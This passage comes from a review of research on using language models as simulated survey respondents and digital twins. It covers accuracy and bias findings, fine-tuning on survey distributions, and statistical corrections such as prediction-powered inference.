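Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of many of these classic experiments, so a team based mainly at Columbia University invited the same participants back for 19 new studies. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or accept an algorithm's role in hiring. The team preregistered the studies, fixing the outcomes and the basic analysis in advance. In all, 1,784 people took part, and *Science Advances* published the results in 2026.

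Each twin was GPT-4.1 with one person's full record, about 128,000 characters, in the prompt. The researchers compared the twins with personas made from 14 demographic facts, a prompt with no information about the person, and random answers. Accuracy is again 1 minus the average gap divided by the range of the scale. They calculated the correlation across people for each outcome and averaged the results.

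| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full twin | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic persona | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Nearly nine tenths of the twins' advantage over random answers came from what the model knew about people in general. Going from 14 facts to more than 500 answers raised accuracy by only 0.002, which could be due to chance. The correlation rose more clearly, but a correlation of 0.197 still accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. (The prompt without personal information has a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

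The twins' average answers typically differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues compare this gap to the error from surveying roughly ten people. The twins' answers varied less than the participants' on 154 of the 164 outcomes (94%).

### Ranking people without matching their answers

The same change in method can improve correlation much more than accuracy. For one outcome, a rating of how little control people felt they had, using full twins instead of demographic personas raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but the accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

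Peng and colleagues explain this with two people who have similar demographics and rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, so the two methods are equally accurate, but only the full twins reproduce the two-point difference and show which person feels less in control.

Squared errors make the relationship easier to calculate. If $m_T$ and $m_H$ are the average answers of the twins and the humans, $s_T$ and $s_H$ are the standard deviations, and $r$ is the correlation, the mean squared error is

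$$\text{MSE} = (m_T - m_H)^2 + s_T^2 + s_H^2 - 2\,r\,s_T\,s_H$$

The correlation appears only in the last term, which is small when the twins' answers barely vary. Suppose the twins and the people have the same average answer, and the people's standard deviation is 1. Predicting the average for everyone gives an error of 1. If the twins' answers have a correlation of 0.2 with the people's and the same standard deviation, the error is 1.6. At that correlation, the error is lowest, at 0.96, when the twins' standard deviation is a fifth of the people's.

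A model with little information about each person is therefore more accurate if its answers stay close to the average, but the resulting sample varies too little. Twins can be both varied and accurate only if the correlation is higher.

### Correlations across questions

The 2024 interview study reported a much higher correlation than the mega-study, but it measured something different, because Park and colleagues correlated each person's predicted and actual answers across questions. Suppose Ann answers 2, 4 and 6 to three questions, Ben answers 1, 5 and 7, and a model predicts 1.5, 4.5 and 6.5 for both. The correlation across questions is above 0.99 for each person, even though the model's predictions do not distinguish Ann from Ben.

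The 2026 version's results for the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits, seem to have the same problem. Simulations that used only demographic facts had a correlation of 0.73 with participants' traits. Yet their average error, 0.65 points on a five-point scale, was no smaller than the error from predicting the sample average for everyone. The correlation probably reflects differences between traits more than differences between people. In *Twin-2K-500*, for example, participants averaged 4.0 for agreeableness and 2.7 for neuroticism.

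Correlations for single questions can be compared with the mega-study's 0.197. The two General Social Survey correlations given earlier, 0.36 and 0.67, are both well above it. The interview-based study's twins therefore seem to distinguish people better on these questions, though by less than the headline correlations suggest.

### Which people and subjects fare worse

The mega-study's twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and religious attendance. Correlations were higher for questions about thinking skills, personality, social conflict and people's dealings with technology. They were lower for politics and for questions where one answer makes a person look good, which the twins tended to choose.

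This uneven accuracy, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias, is one of five distortions they name. Another is insufficient individuation, where the twins stay too close to what the model would answer for anyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers differed on average by 0.175 from those the model gave with no personal information, and by 0.252 from the real person's.

They call a third distortion stereotyping, because the twins were even closer to the demographic personas, at a distance of 0.132. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, which carries the journal's news release, describes this as answering like an average woman instead of an individual one. These distances are not conclusive, because people's answers include moods and slips that no simulation could predict, so two simulations will usually be closer to each other than either is to a person.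 The extra answers barely improved accuracy, which is better evidence of stereotyping.

The fourth is ideological bias. The twins trusted other people more than the participants did and were more willing to pay taxes for health care. They were also more accepting of hiring algorithms and less bothered by targeted online advertising. They rated ideas attributed to humans as less creative.

The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins correctly answered factual questions that participants got wrong, and they did not show some common biases in consumer choice. They did show a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with whichever option applies if one does nothing, in a famous test of it, but not in a newly designed test. A researcher who validated the twins on the famous test would have concluded that they share this human tendency.

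The mega-study also asked 68 people, mostly academics and managers, to predict the results of five experiments. The effect among humans was within the margin of error of the group's predictions in all five, but the effect among twins was outside it in three. Experts' intuitions about people evidently don't reliably predict when a twin will fail.

### Whether the model or the data is at fault

Switching to other models did not solve the problem. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Centaur, which did worse than GPT. The original GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to 0 gave the highest correlation, 0.232. A summary one tenth as long as the full record worked about as well as the record itself.

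They then tested how well the 500 answers could predict new ones. For each outcome, they trained a conventional machine-learning program on the full records of up to 650 participants and their answers to the new question, then used it to predict other participants' answers. Even when trained on 650 people, the program's average correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins were given nobody's answers to the new question, but their average correlation matched that of the program trained on about 180 people. Their accuracy matched that of the program trained on about 75.

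So the language model used a good part of the information that the program could find, and much of the shortfall comes from the data. The program's performance is not a firm upper limit, since 650 people is a small sample for learning which of 500 answers matter. But the result makes it less likely that a stronger model alone could simulate people faithfully from these questionnaires.

The questions also matter, which may be why the two groups reached such different conclusions. The General Social Survey asks about religion, family and politics, and people's interviews and other answers are often directly relevant to those topics, whereas the mega-study asked about unfamiliar situations. The economic games support this explanation, because the same people's interviews and survey answers improved predictions of their opinions but not of how they shared money.

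### The same distortions in a newer simulation

The 2026 version of the interview study responds directly to the mega-study. It confirms that simulations given only demographic facts fail the test of individuation, since they agreed with a simulation of nobody in particular 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Twins given both the interview and the survey agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time. Unlike the mega-study's twins, they were closer to the person than to the generic simulation.

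Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions across the whole sample. For seven of them, using interviews and surveys instead of demographic facts closed 46% to 64% of the gap to the human figures.

| Measure | Demographic facts | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
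| Average correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The eighth, hyper-rationality in the economic games, did not improve. The exaggerated experimental effects remain a serious problem for anyone who uses twins to plan an experiment, because a researcher who expects an effect five times its real size will recruit far too few people to detect it. The fivefold figure comes from only five experiments, although the twins ranked those five by size of effect almost correctly.

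Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and two others have financial interests in such companies. The team collected the data before the companies existed but revised the paper afterwards. Other academics can access the code and participants' survey answers, so they can check most of the analysis, but not how the team built each twin from an interview.

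### Twins and psychological tests

Psychologists measure a personality trait with several questions, so a digital twin's score is meaningful only if the questions relate to one another as they do for people. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested whether the questions fall into the same groups for twins as for people, so that those about extraversion, for example, go together. They also tested metric invariance, which means that each question is as strongly tied to its trait for twins as for people.

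The researchers built twins of the Twin-2K-500 participants with four recent models and varied the information in the prompt. One model, Gemma 4 31B, sorted the questions into the expected five traits with every prompt, while the others did so with only some. No set of twins met the second condition, and more than half of the questions had a significantly different weight. In a second dataset, from a survey during the COVID-19 pandemic, fewer than half of the questions did.

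Zhang and Ma found that simulated twins can reach similar openness scores through different combinations of answers. If the twins score higher on openness than people do, a researcher therefore can't tell whether the twins are more open or the test works differently for them.

Their other results agree with the mega-study's. In a test of six models on the original 17 tasks, correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across one person's answers were much higher. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 biases tested. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, far more than the others, so the choice of model can matter a lot for a particular effect even when overall accuracy is similar.

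Zhang and Ma's twins simulated people at different stages of the pandemic. Giving the models the date, the state of the outbreak or recent events hardly changed their accuracy, although they usually recognised the period. Twins like these could miss a change of opinion even when the prompt describes its cause.

### Which information helps

The relevance of the information matters more than the amount. In Zhang and Ma's personality tests, a selection of answers related to the Big Five worked nearly as well as the full record, while demographic facts alone did much worse.

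Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, found a similar benefit with Europeans over 50. They compared simulations based on seven demographic facts with twins based on about 175 of a person's answers on health, work and money. The twins gave more varied answers and made more of the mistakes that real people make on financial questions, though still fewer than real people do.

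In a related test with American data, both kinds of simulation reproduced the finding that people save more for retirement if they tolerate risk, think about the future and know about finance. Only the twins reproduced how the effect of each factor depends on the others. Even then, some effects had the wrong size or direction.

Social-media posts are a much weaker basis for simulating a person. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026), four older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, read people's Facebook posts and completed a 60-question personality test as those people. Their answers were not consistently more accurate than their default answers, and longer extracts did not reliably reduce the error. Predictions were best for people near the middle of each trait and often poor for those at the extremes. An average error would not show this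 difference, because most people are near the middle.

More information about a person can also describe their present views without showing how they would respond to something new. *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, reports a test of this by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere. The researchers interviewed 54 people about universal health care, public surveillance and denser housing, and had language models predict each person's current beliefs and their answers in new hypothetical situations.

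The best accuracy for current beliefs was 77.6%. For new situations it was 68.6%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while participants matched their own answers 85.7% of the time two weeks later. The interviews raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new situations from 39.8% to 63.1%. But longer interviews did not steadily improve accuracy, and with one Qwen model it fell from 61.8% to 59.0% as the number of interview rounds grew.

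When a person's opinion on health care changed, GPT-4o predicted the direction with 88.9% accuracy. But it was right only 49.4% of the time about whether a new situation would change the person's mind. An interview may reveal that someone cares about both cost and fairness, but not how high the cost would have to be before they withdrew their support.

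## Improving simulated samples with human answers

A longer interview gives a model more information about one person, but it doesn't correct the model's general errors about people. Researchers can reduce those errors by training the model on other people's answers to past surveys, or by surveying a small number of people and using their answers to correct the simulated results.

### Training on a group's whole distribution of answers

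Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on SubPOP, a dataset they built from Pew surveys. It has 3,229 training questions, with the answers of 22 groups of Americans, such as people living in the South. One question asks how likely it is that a woman will lose a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man. Each training example names a group, asks the question and gives the share of the group that chose each answer. The training then moves the model's probabilities for the answer letters towards those shares by minimising

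$$L = \sum_a P_{\text{human}}(a)\, \ln \frac{P_{\text{human}}(a)}{P_{\text{model}}(a)}$$

averaged over all questions and groups. Here $a$ is an answer. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose 60% of a group choose A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C:

| Model's probabilities for A, B and C | Loss |
|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.04 |
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 0.31 |
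| 100%, 0%, 0% | infinite |

The loss is largest when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that some people choose, a typical error of instruction-tuned models. Training on each group's most common answer, as Tan and colleagues did in Singapore, would push the model towards the last row. Training on individual choices, as was done for Centaur, would ideally give the same result as this loss, but the model needs many people's choices to learn what share of people choose each answer.

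Suh and colleagues also tested an earlier method, Modular Pluralism, which combines models trained on the writing of different communities. It got a group's most common answer wrong 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for ordinary prompting. But its answer distributions were further from the human ones than a uniform distribution would have been.

### New questions, groups and surveys

Researchers can test a model on groups, questions or whole surveys held back from training. A new group is usually an easier test than a new question, because the model has seen other groups answer the same questions. For a new question, it must infer the answers from questions on other subjects. A survey by another organisation may also differ in style and in how it recruits people.

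Suh and colleagues tested their models on about 500 Pew questions from surveys outside the training data, and on 133 from the General Social Survey, run by the research organisation NORC. They measured how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the human distribution. A baseline that gave every option an equal share scored 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the General Social Survey questions. A sample redrawn from the human respondents scored about 0.03.

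| Model | Pew, best prompt | Pew, after training | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Training reduced the error by 32–42%, but even the best model was about three times as far from the human results as a redrawn human sample was. These models are old, and the best current ones might have a lower error before training.

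The training also helped with groups that were not in the data. Llama 2 7B's training data included no results for particular age groups, but training still closed 45% of the gap between the model's original error and the human sample's error for those groups, compared with 47% for the groups in the data.

This could happen if the model had only learned how Americans in general answer. To check, Suh and colleagues compared its predictions for one education group with the real answers of the others. After training, the predictions matched another group's answers less closely the further apart the two groups were in education. Real people's answers follow the same pattern. The model did not show this pattern before training, but did afterwards, even though the training data included only two of the six education groups.

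More survey data would reduce error further, but slowly. A quarter of the data gave 72–78% of the total improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions with the same groups, to reduce its error from 0.096 to 0.07.

### How much the country matters

*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same loss to train seven models on World Values Survey data covering 150 questions in 46 countries. It tested the models on other countries, including eight in Africa, and on questions from a later part of the survey.

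They also repeated each test after replacing the country in the prompt with a randomly chosen one. A model that has learned how countries differ should do much worse with the wrong country. The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, measured with the same kind of distance.

| Test | Before training | After training, random country | After training, right country |
|---|---|---|---|
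| African countries, familiar questions | 0.139 | 0.077 | 0.060 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.130 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.126 | 0.082 | 0.080 |
| Average of all five tests | 0.136 | 0.076 | 0.067 |

On average, 87% of the improvement remained when the prompt named a random country, so this model had mostly learned how people anywhere tend to answer such questions. Naming the right country helped noticeably with familiar questions but hardly at all with new ones. The comparison somewhat understates the value of naming the right country, since a random country may resemble it.

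The trained models' predictions also differed less between countries than people's answers do. Cao and colleagues did find improvements on a separate Pew survey, where Llama 3 identified the most common answer 56% of the time in ten familiar countries, up from 47%. But they advise against using language models to simulate survey distributions for now, with or without this training.

### Training on experiments

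In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models called Socrates on individual answers from experiments. Their dataset has 2.9 million answers from 400,491 Americans in 210 studies. In a typical study, participants read different texts and then answer the same question, such as how worried they are about the economy. The researchers trained the models on 170 of the studies and tested them on the other 40.

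| Source of the predictions | Accuracy for individuals | Distance from the human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 61.2% | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o with five example answers | 73.2% | 0.161 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B before training | 72.9% | 0.205 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B trained on answers | 69.5% | 0.151 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B trained on contrasting pairs | 74.0% | 0.181 |
| Sample redrawn from the participants | – | 0.125 |

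Training Qwen on human answers brought its answer distribution 26% closer to the human distribution than before, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. Adding five examples to GPT-4o's prompt closed more than half of that gap without any training.

Accuracy for individuals fell, as it tends to when a model reproduces the variety of people's answers. Training on the contrasting pairs, in which two people had answered the same question differently, taught the model to prefer each person's own answer to the other's. This improved accuracy, but the distribution matched less well than with ordinary training.

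Results were much better when the model was trained on part of the same experiment. Kolluri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on three quarters of the conditions (the versions that different participants saw) and tested it on the rest. The distance between simulated and human answers fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063, closer than a redrawn human sample. They suggest that models can predict how a change of text affects people's answers but get the answers before the change wrong.

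Another explanation is that most texts change people's answers only slightly, so a model could score well by repeating the distribution from the conditions it had seen, which amounts to predicting no treatment effect. A close match within each condition is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict which text works best.

### Unseen questions in Taiwan

Human answers can also go into the prompt instead of the training data. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three open models five demographic facts about each Taiwanese voter and the voter's answers to 28 questions, and had them predict the voter's answers to 14 more. The data came from a Mandarin telephone survey of 1,206 people after the 2024 election. For comparison, the researchers trained conventional programs on about 960 people's answers to those 14 questions.

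| Method | Exact answers predicted | Spread, relative to people's |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 46.6% | – |
| Logistic regression, demographic facts only | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| Random forest, facts and 28 answers | 58.3% | 0.72 |

The best language model came within about six points of the random forest without any training on these voters. It also kept more of the variation in human answers than the random forest did, so Ku and colleagues argue that simulated answers vary too little partly because they are predicted from limited information about people.

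The language models had help with the 14 "unseen" questions. The prompt included the whole population's distribution of answers to each one, so a model could get 46.6% right by always choosing the most common answer. Qwen's knowledge of people and the voter's own answers together added only 5.5 points. The voter's 28 answers also included at least one on a subject related to each of the 14 questions.

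Accuracy depended on how closely a question followed party lines. On average, the models correctly predicted respondents' answers about which party would best improve welfare 67% of the time, slightly more often than the random forest. They were right only 23% of the time about Taiwan's independence or unification with China, which the survey measured on an 11-point scale, while the random forest was right 56% of the time. The researchers think answers on this scale are hard to predict from other questions, and that safety training may also lead models to give evasive answers on the topic. Removing the safety training improved Gemma's predictions on this question but worsened those of gpt-oss, so it is unclear whether safety training contributed to the low accuracy.

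### Correcting a simulated average

A researcher with 960 people's answers to a question can already estimate public opinion quite well without a model, so simulated answers are useful only if they make the estimate more precise. In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a way to do this called prediction-powered inference. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) traces the idea to older econometric methods for correcting faulty measurements.

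The method starts from an identity. The average human answer equals the average simulated answer plus the average gap between the two. A researcher can estimate the first part from many simulated people and the second from a few real ones. Suppose a model simulates $N$ people, and $n$ real people answer the same question. The model also predicts the answer of each real person. Then

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{simulated}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\text{human}_j - \text{simulated}_j)$$

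Suppose 62% of 10,000 simulated adults support a policy. Among 500 real people, 51% support it, but the model predicted 60% for them. The model overestimated their support by 9 points, so the corrected estimate is 62% − 9 points, or 53%.

This removes the model's bias because the bias appears in both sums with opposite signs. If the model overestimates everyone's support by another 10 points, the simulated average rises to 72%, the gap becomes −19 points, and the estimate is still 53%. Even random simulated answers would not bias the estimate, although they would make it less precise.

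The calculation can also be written as 51% plus 2 points, the amount by which the model's average for all 10,000 people exceeds its average for the 500. The model predicted slightly less support among the 500 than in the population, which suggests that the sample leaned against the policy by chance, and adding the 2 points adjusts for that.

#### Who has to answer

The real people must be a random sample of the population that the simulated people represent. Suppose half the population is under 50, and the model overestimates support by 2 points in that half and by 12 points in the other. The right correction is to subtract 7 points. A researcher who surveyed only people under 50 would subtract 2 and end up with an estimate 5 points too high.

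Weighting by age would fix this if the sample included some older people, but it wouldn't correct for differences the researcher hasn't measured. If people who agree to take surveys are unusually trusting, the corrected result will be close to what a larger survey of the same trusting people would find. Prediction-powered inference therefore doesn't solve the problem of low response rates in real polls.

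### How many interviews the simulated answers replace

The full 2-point adjustment in the example assumes that the model can tell which people are likely to support the policy. If it does this badly, the adjustment adds noise. Researchers therefore multiply it by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\mu}_\lambda = \overline{\text{human}}_n + \lambda\,(\overline{\text{simulated}}_N - \overline{\text{simulated}}_n)$$

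With unlimited simulated people, the only uncertainty comes from the $n$ real ones. If $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers, and $r$ is their correlation across people, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_H^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_S^2 - 2\lambda r\,\sigma_H\sigma_S}{n}$$

Suppose the two standard deviations are equal and $r$ is 0.2. With a weight of 1, the simulation leaves the poll unbiased but raises its variance to 1.6 times that of the human answers alone, so the 500 interviews give only as much precision as 312 would without the simulation.

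The variance is lowest when $\lambda = r\sigma_H/\sigma_S$, which is 0.2 in this case. The adjustment shrinks from 2 points to 0.4, and the estimate is 51.4%. Putting this weight into the formula gives a variance of $\sigma_H^2(1-r^2)/n$. Since $m$ human answers on their own have a variance of $\sigma_H^2/m$, the $n$ answers are now worth

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

| Correlation | Value of 1,000 human answers | Gain |
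|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,042 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 1,099 | 10% |
| 0.55 | 1,434 | 43% |
| 0.7 | 1,961 | 96% |
| 0.9 | 5,263 | 426% |

The digital twins in Peng and colleagues' mega-study had an average correlation of about 0.2, which adds 4% to the effective sample size. On the question about lack of control, where the correlation was about 0.55, they would add 43%. This gain depends on the correlation across people on one question, so it can't be estimated from the high correlations across questions that many studies report.

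When simulated answers correlate only weakly with human ones, the money they save may barely cover their cost. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) uses example prices of 5 dollars per human answer and 1 cent per simulated one. At these prices, adding 10,000 simulated people to 1,000 interviews would cost 110 dollars, including predictions for the people interviewed. With a correlation of 0.2, the simulated answers would be worth about 38 more interviews, or 190 dollars.

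An unlimited supply of simulated people is also easier to get with some methods than others. A census can provide as many demographic personas as needed, but their correlation in the mega-study was only 0.145, which adds 2%. Each additional digital twin needs a real person who has already filled in a long questionnaire.

Pollsters will probably also gain less precision than the formula predicts because they already adjust their samples for age, education and other known facts. The simulated answers add precision only to the extent that they predict differences in people's answers that those facts do not.

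### Experiments with real and simulated participants

In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) apply the correction to experiments. They treat human answers as the standard and simulated ones as extra evidence that may be informative. They also give a method for choosing the most efficient mix of human and simulated participants before an experiment starts.

The researcher corrects the treatment and control group averages, then subtracts one from the other. If a simulation predicts a 10-point effect and the real participants show a 2-point effect, the human answers remove the exaggeration. Van Loon and Kanopka allow a different weight for each group, because a model may predict one group better.

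A model can also answer for the same simulated person under both conditions, which a real participant usually cannot do. Subtracting one answer from the other removes that person's general tendency to answer high or low, so the predicted effect is less noisy.

In van Loon and Kanopka's example, $5,000 pays for 1,000 human participants and gives a standard error of 0.060. Spending the same money on 970 human participants and 7,500 simulated ones lowers the standard error to 0.043, about as much as adding 900 human participants would. But the example uses artificial data in which the predictions correlate with the human answers at roughly 0.64 to 0.77, far higher than most digital twins have achieved.

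### Conditions for valid use

Success in one study does not show that a model can replace people in the next. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison with 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people. A simulation that finds an effect nearly every time will reproduce most published findings, but it is useless for discovering which new ideas are wrong.

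Ludwig and colleagues reach the same conclusion mathematically. Even if a model's answers are nearly always close to the truth, its small errors can be correlated with the variable under study. If a model slightly overestimates support among women, for example, its answers will show a difference between women and men that does not exist. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that researchers need either a model without errors or a sample of human answers to correct the model's answers.

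One test of this correction used a task with known answers, labelling the subjects of bills in the US Congress. Each trial drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for 250. Estimates from the models' labels alone were often badly biased. Estimates corrected with the 250 human labels were nearly unbiased, and more precise than estimates from those human labels alone. Reading a bill's subject from its description is much easier than predicting a stranger's opinion, so the gain from simulated survey answers should be smaller.

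The correction also limits the damage from analysts' freedom to choose models and prompts. Whichever they choose, they are estimating the same human average, so a bad prompt makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

#### Leakage from training data

A second condition is that a model's predictions must be tested on results that were not in its training data. Ludwig and colleagues call violations of this condition training leakage. When they gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 bill descriptions, it completed 344 word for word. Telling it to ignore anything after the bill's date only reduced the number to 330. With 10,000 financial headlines, the same instruction increased the number of exact completions from 60 to 73.

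The safest test uses a model whose weights were public before the survey took place. Confidential data that never appeared online can also work.

Leakage is less of a problem for the correction. A model that has memorized a published national figure will apply it to people both inside and outside the human sample, so the error cancels as before. Leakage is more harmful when the model was trained on the answers of the particular people in the sample. If a researcher trains a model on 500 people's answers and then measures the gap on the same 500, the measured gap will be smaller than the gap for everyone else.

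Researchers avoid this by training on some people's answers and correcting with other people's. Similarly, Van Loon and Kanopka split the human sample in two, choose the weight $\lambda$ using one half and apply it to the other, then swap the halves.

#### Using both remedies

*Beyond the Mean* describes training and correction as complementary. It cites *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), which tested several combinations of the two and found that even a few human answers can reduce bias. Training can make the simulated answers more informative, and correction then removes the remaining bias. With a fixed budget, though, each human answer used for training leaves one fewer for correction.

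The simulated answers that work best for a correction differ from those that make the most realistic sample. Drawing each person's yes or no at random from the model's probabilities makes the sample realistic but lowers its correlation with the real answers, so a researcher who wants a precise average should use the probabilities directly.

### Where defenders and critics agree

Defenders and critics of simulated samples come closest to agreeing on their use in preparing studies of real people. Suh and colleagues want survey designers to use their models to pilot questions, find groups that need larger samples and test the analysis in advance, but not to replace respondents. Ku and colleagues accept exploratory uses but consider their models too inaccurate to replace a survey. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which researchers simulate several designs and test the most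 promising with people.

If simulated people in the pilot like a bad question, real respondents in the later study will reveal the problem, but if they dislike a good one, the researcher may drop it and never find out that it was good. Simulated people who know too much are also unlikely to notice that a question is confusing.

Stanford University lists estimating sample sizes among the possible uses of simulations. This is risky because simulations often exaggerate effects, and a researcher who expects an effect twice its real size will recruit only a quarter of the people required.

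### Where they divide

Opinions differ most about using simulations where human answers are scarce. Hullman and colleagues cite researchers who propose simulating elites, small minorities and people in the past. Simulating these groups would save the most work, but the results are also the hardest to correct. Nobody can survey a random sample of voters from 1950, and 30 interviews with members of a small minority give only a rough estimate of the model's error.

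For the same reason, Hullman and colleagues reject uncorrected simulations as evidence in confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis set out in advance. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka also call replacing human subjects unreliable and prefer to use predictions as additional measurements in real experiments. NORC argues in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* that trustworthy research still needs high-quality human data. Like other survey organisations, it has a commercial as well as a scientific interest in this position, since it sells surveys of its own panel.

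#### Simulated focus groups for political parties

Political parties use focus groups, which are guided discussions among a few people, to learn how voters talk and to try out messages. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed two researchers about replacing the participants with language models.

Claudio Novelli, of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, and colleagues wrote rules for when a political party may use simulated voters. If the party wants to understand how people make sense of politics, it should not use a simulation, because silence, embarrassment and body language are part of what a focus group reveals. If it wants help with a decision, whether it may use a simulation depends on the risk and on how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones. The rules allow simulations for internal brainstorming but not for deciding whether to enter an alliance with another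 party.

Novelli considers a persona invented by a chatbot the weakest kind of simulated voter. Such personas behave like average people and leave out unusual people, who can be important in changing others' minds. Digital twins of real voters may be more accurate but raise legal problems and need more computing. He prefers a simulated population that matches the real one statistically without copying any individual.

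These rules leave a party to judge the quality of its own simulation. Prediction-powered inference cannot help it directly, because the method corrects numbers, while a discussion produces arguments and phrases. The party could, however, test the messages from a simulated discussion in a survey of real voters.

Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, objects for a different reason. Politicians help decide what the public thinks about. If they learn what people think from AI and repeat it back to them, she fears that the shared picture of public opinion will have something artificial at its core. She accepts that human focus groups never gave a perfect picture of the public either. A later poll might not reveal the problem, because by then real voters would have heard the messages a party had developed with simulated voters.
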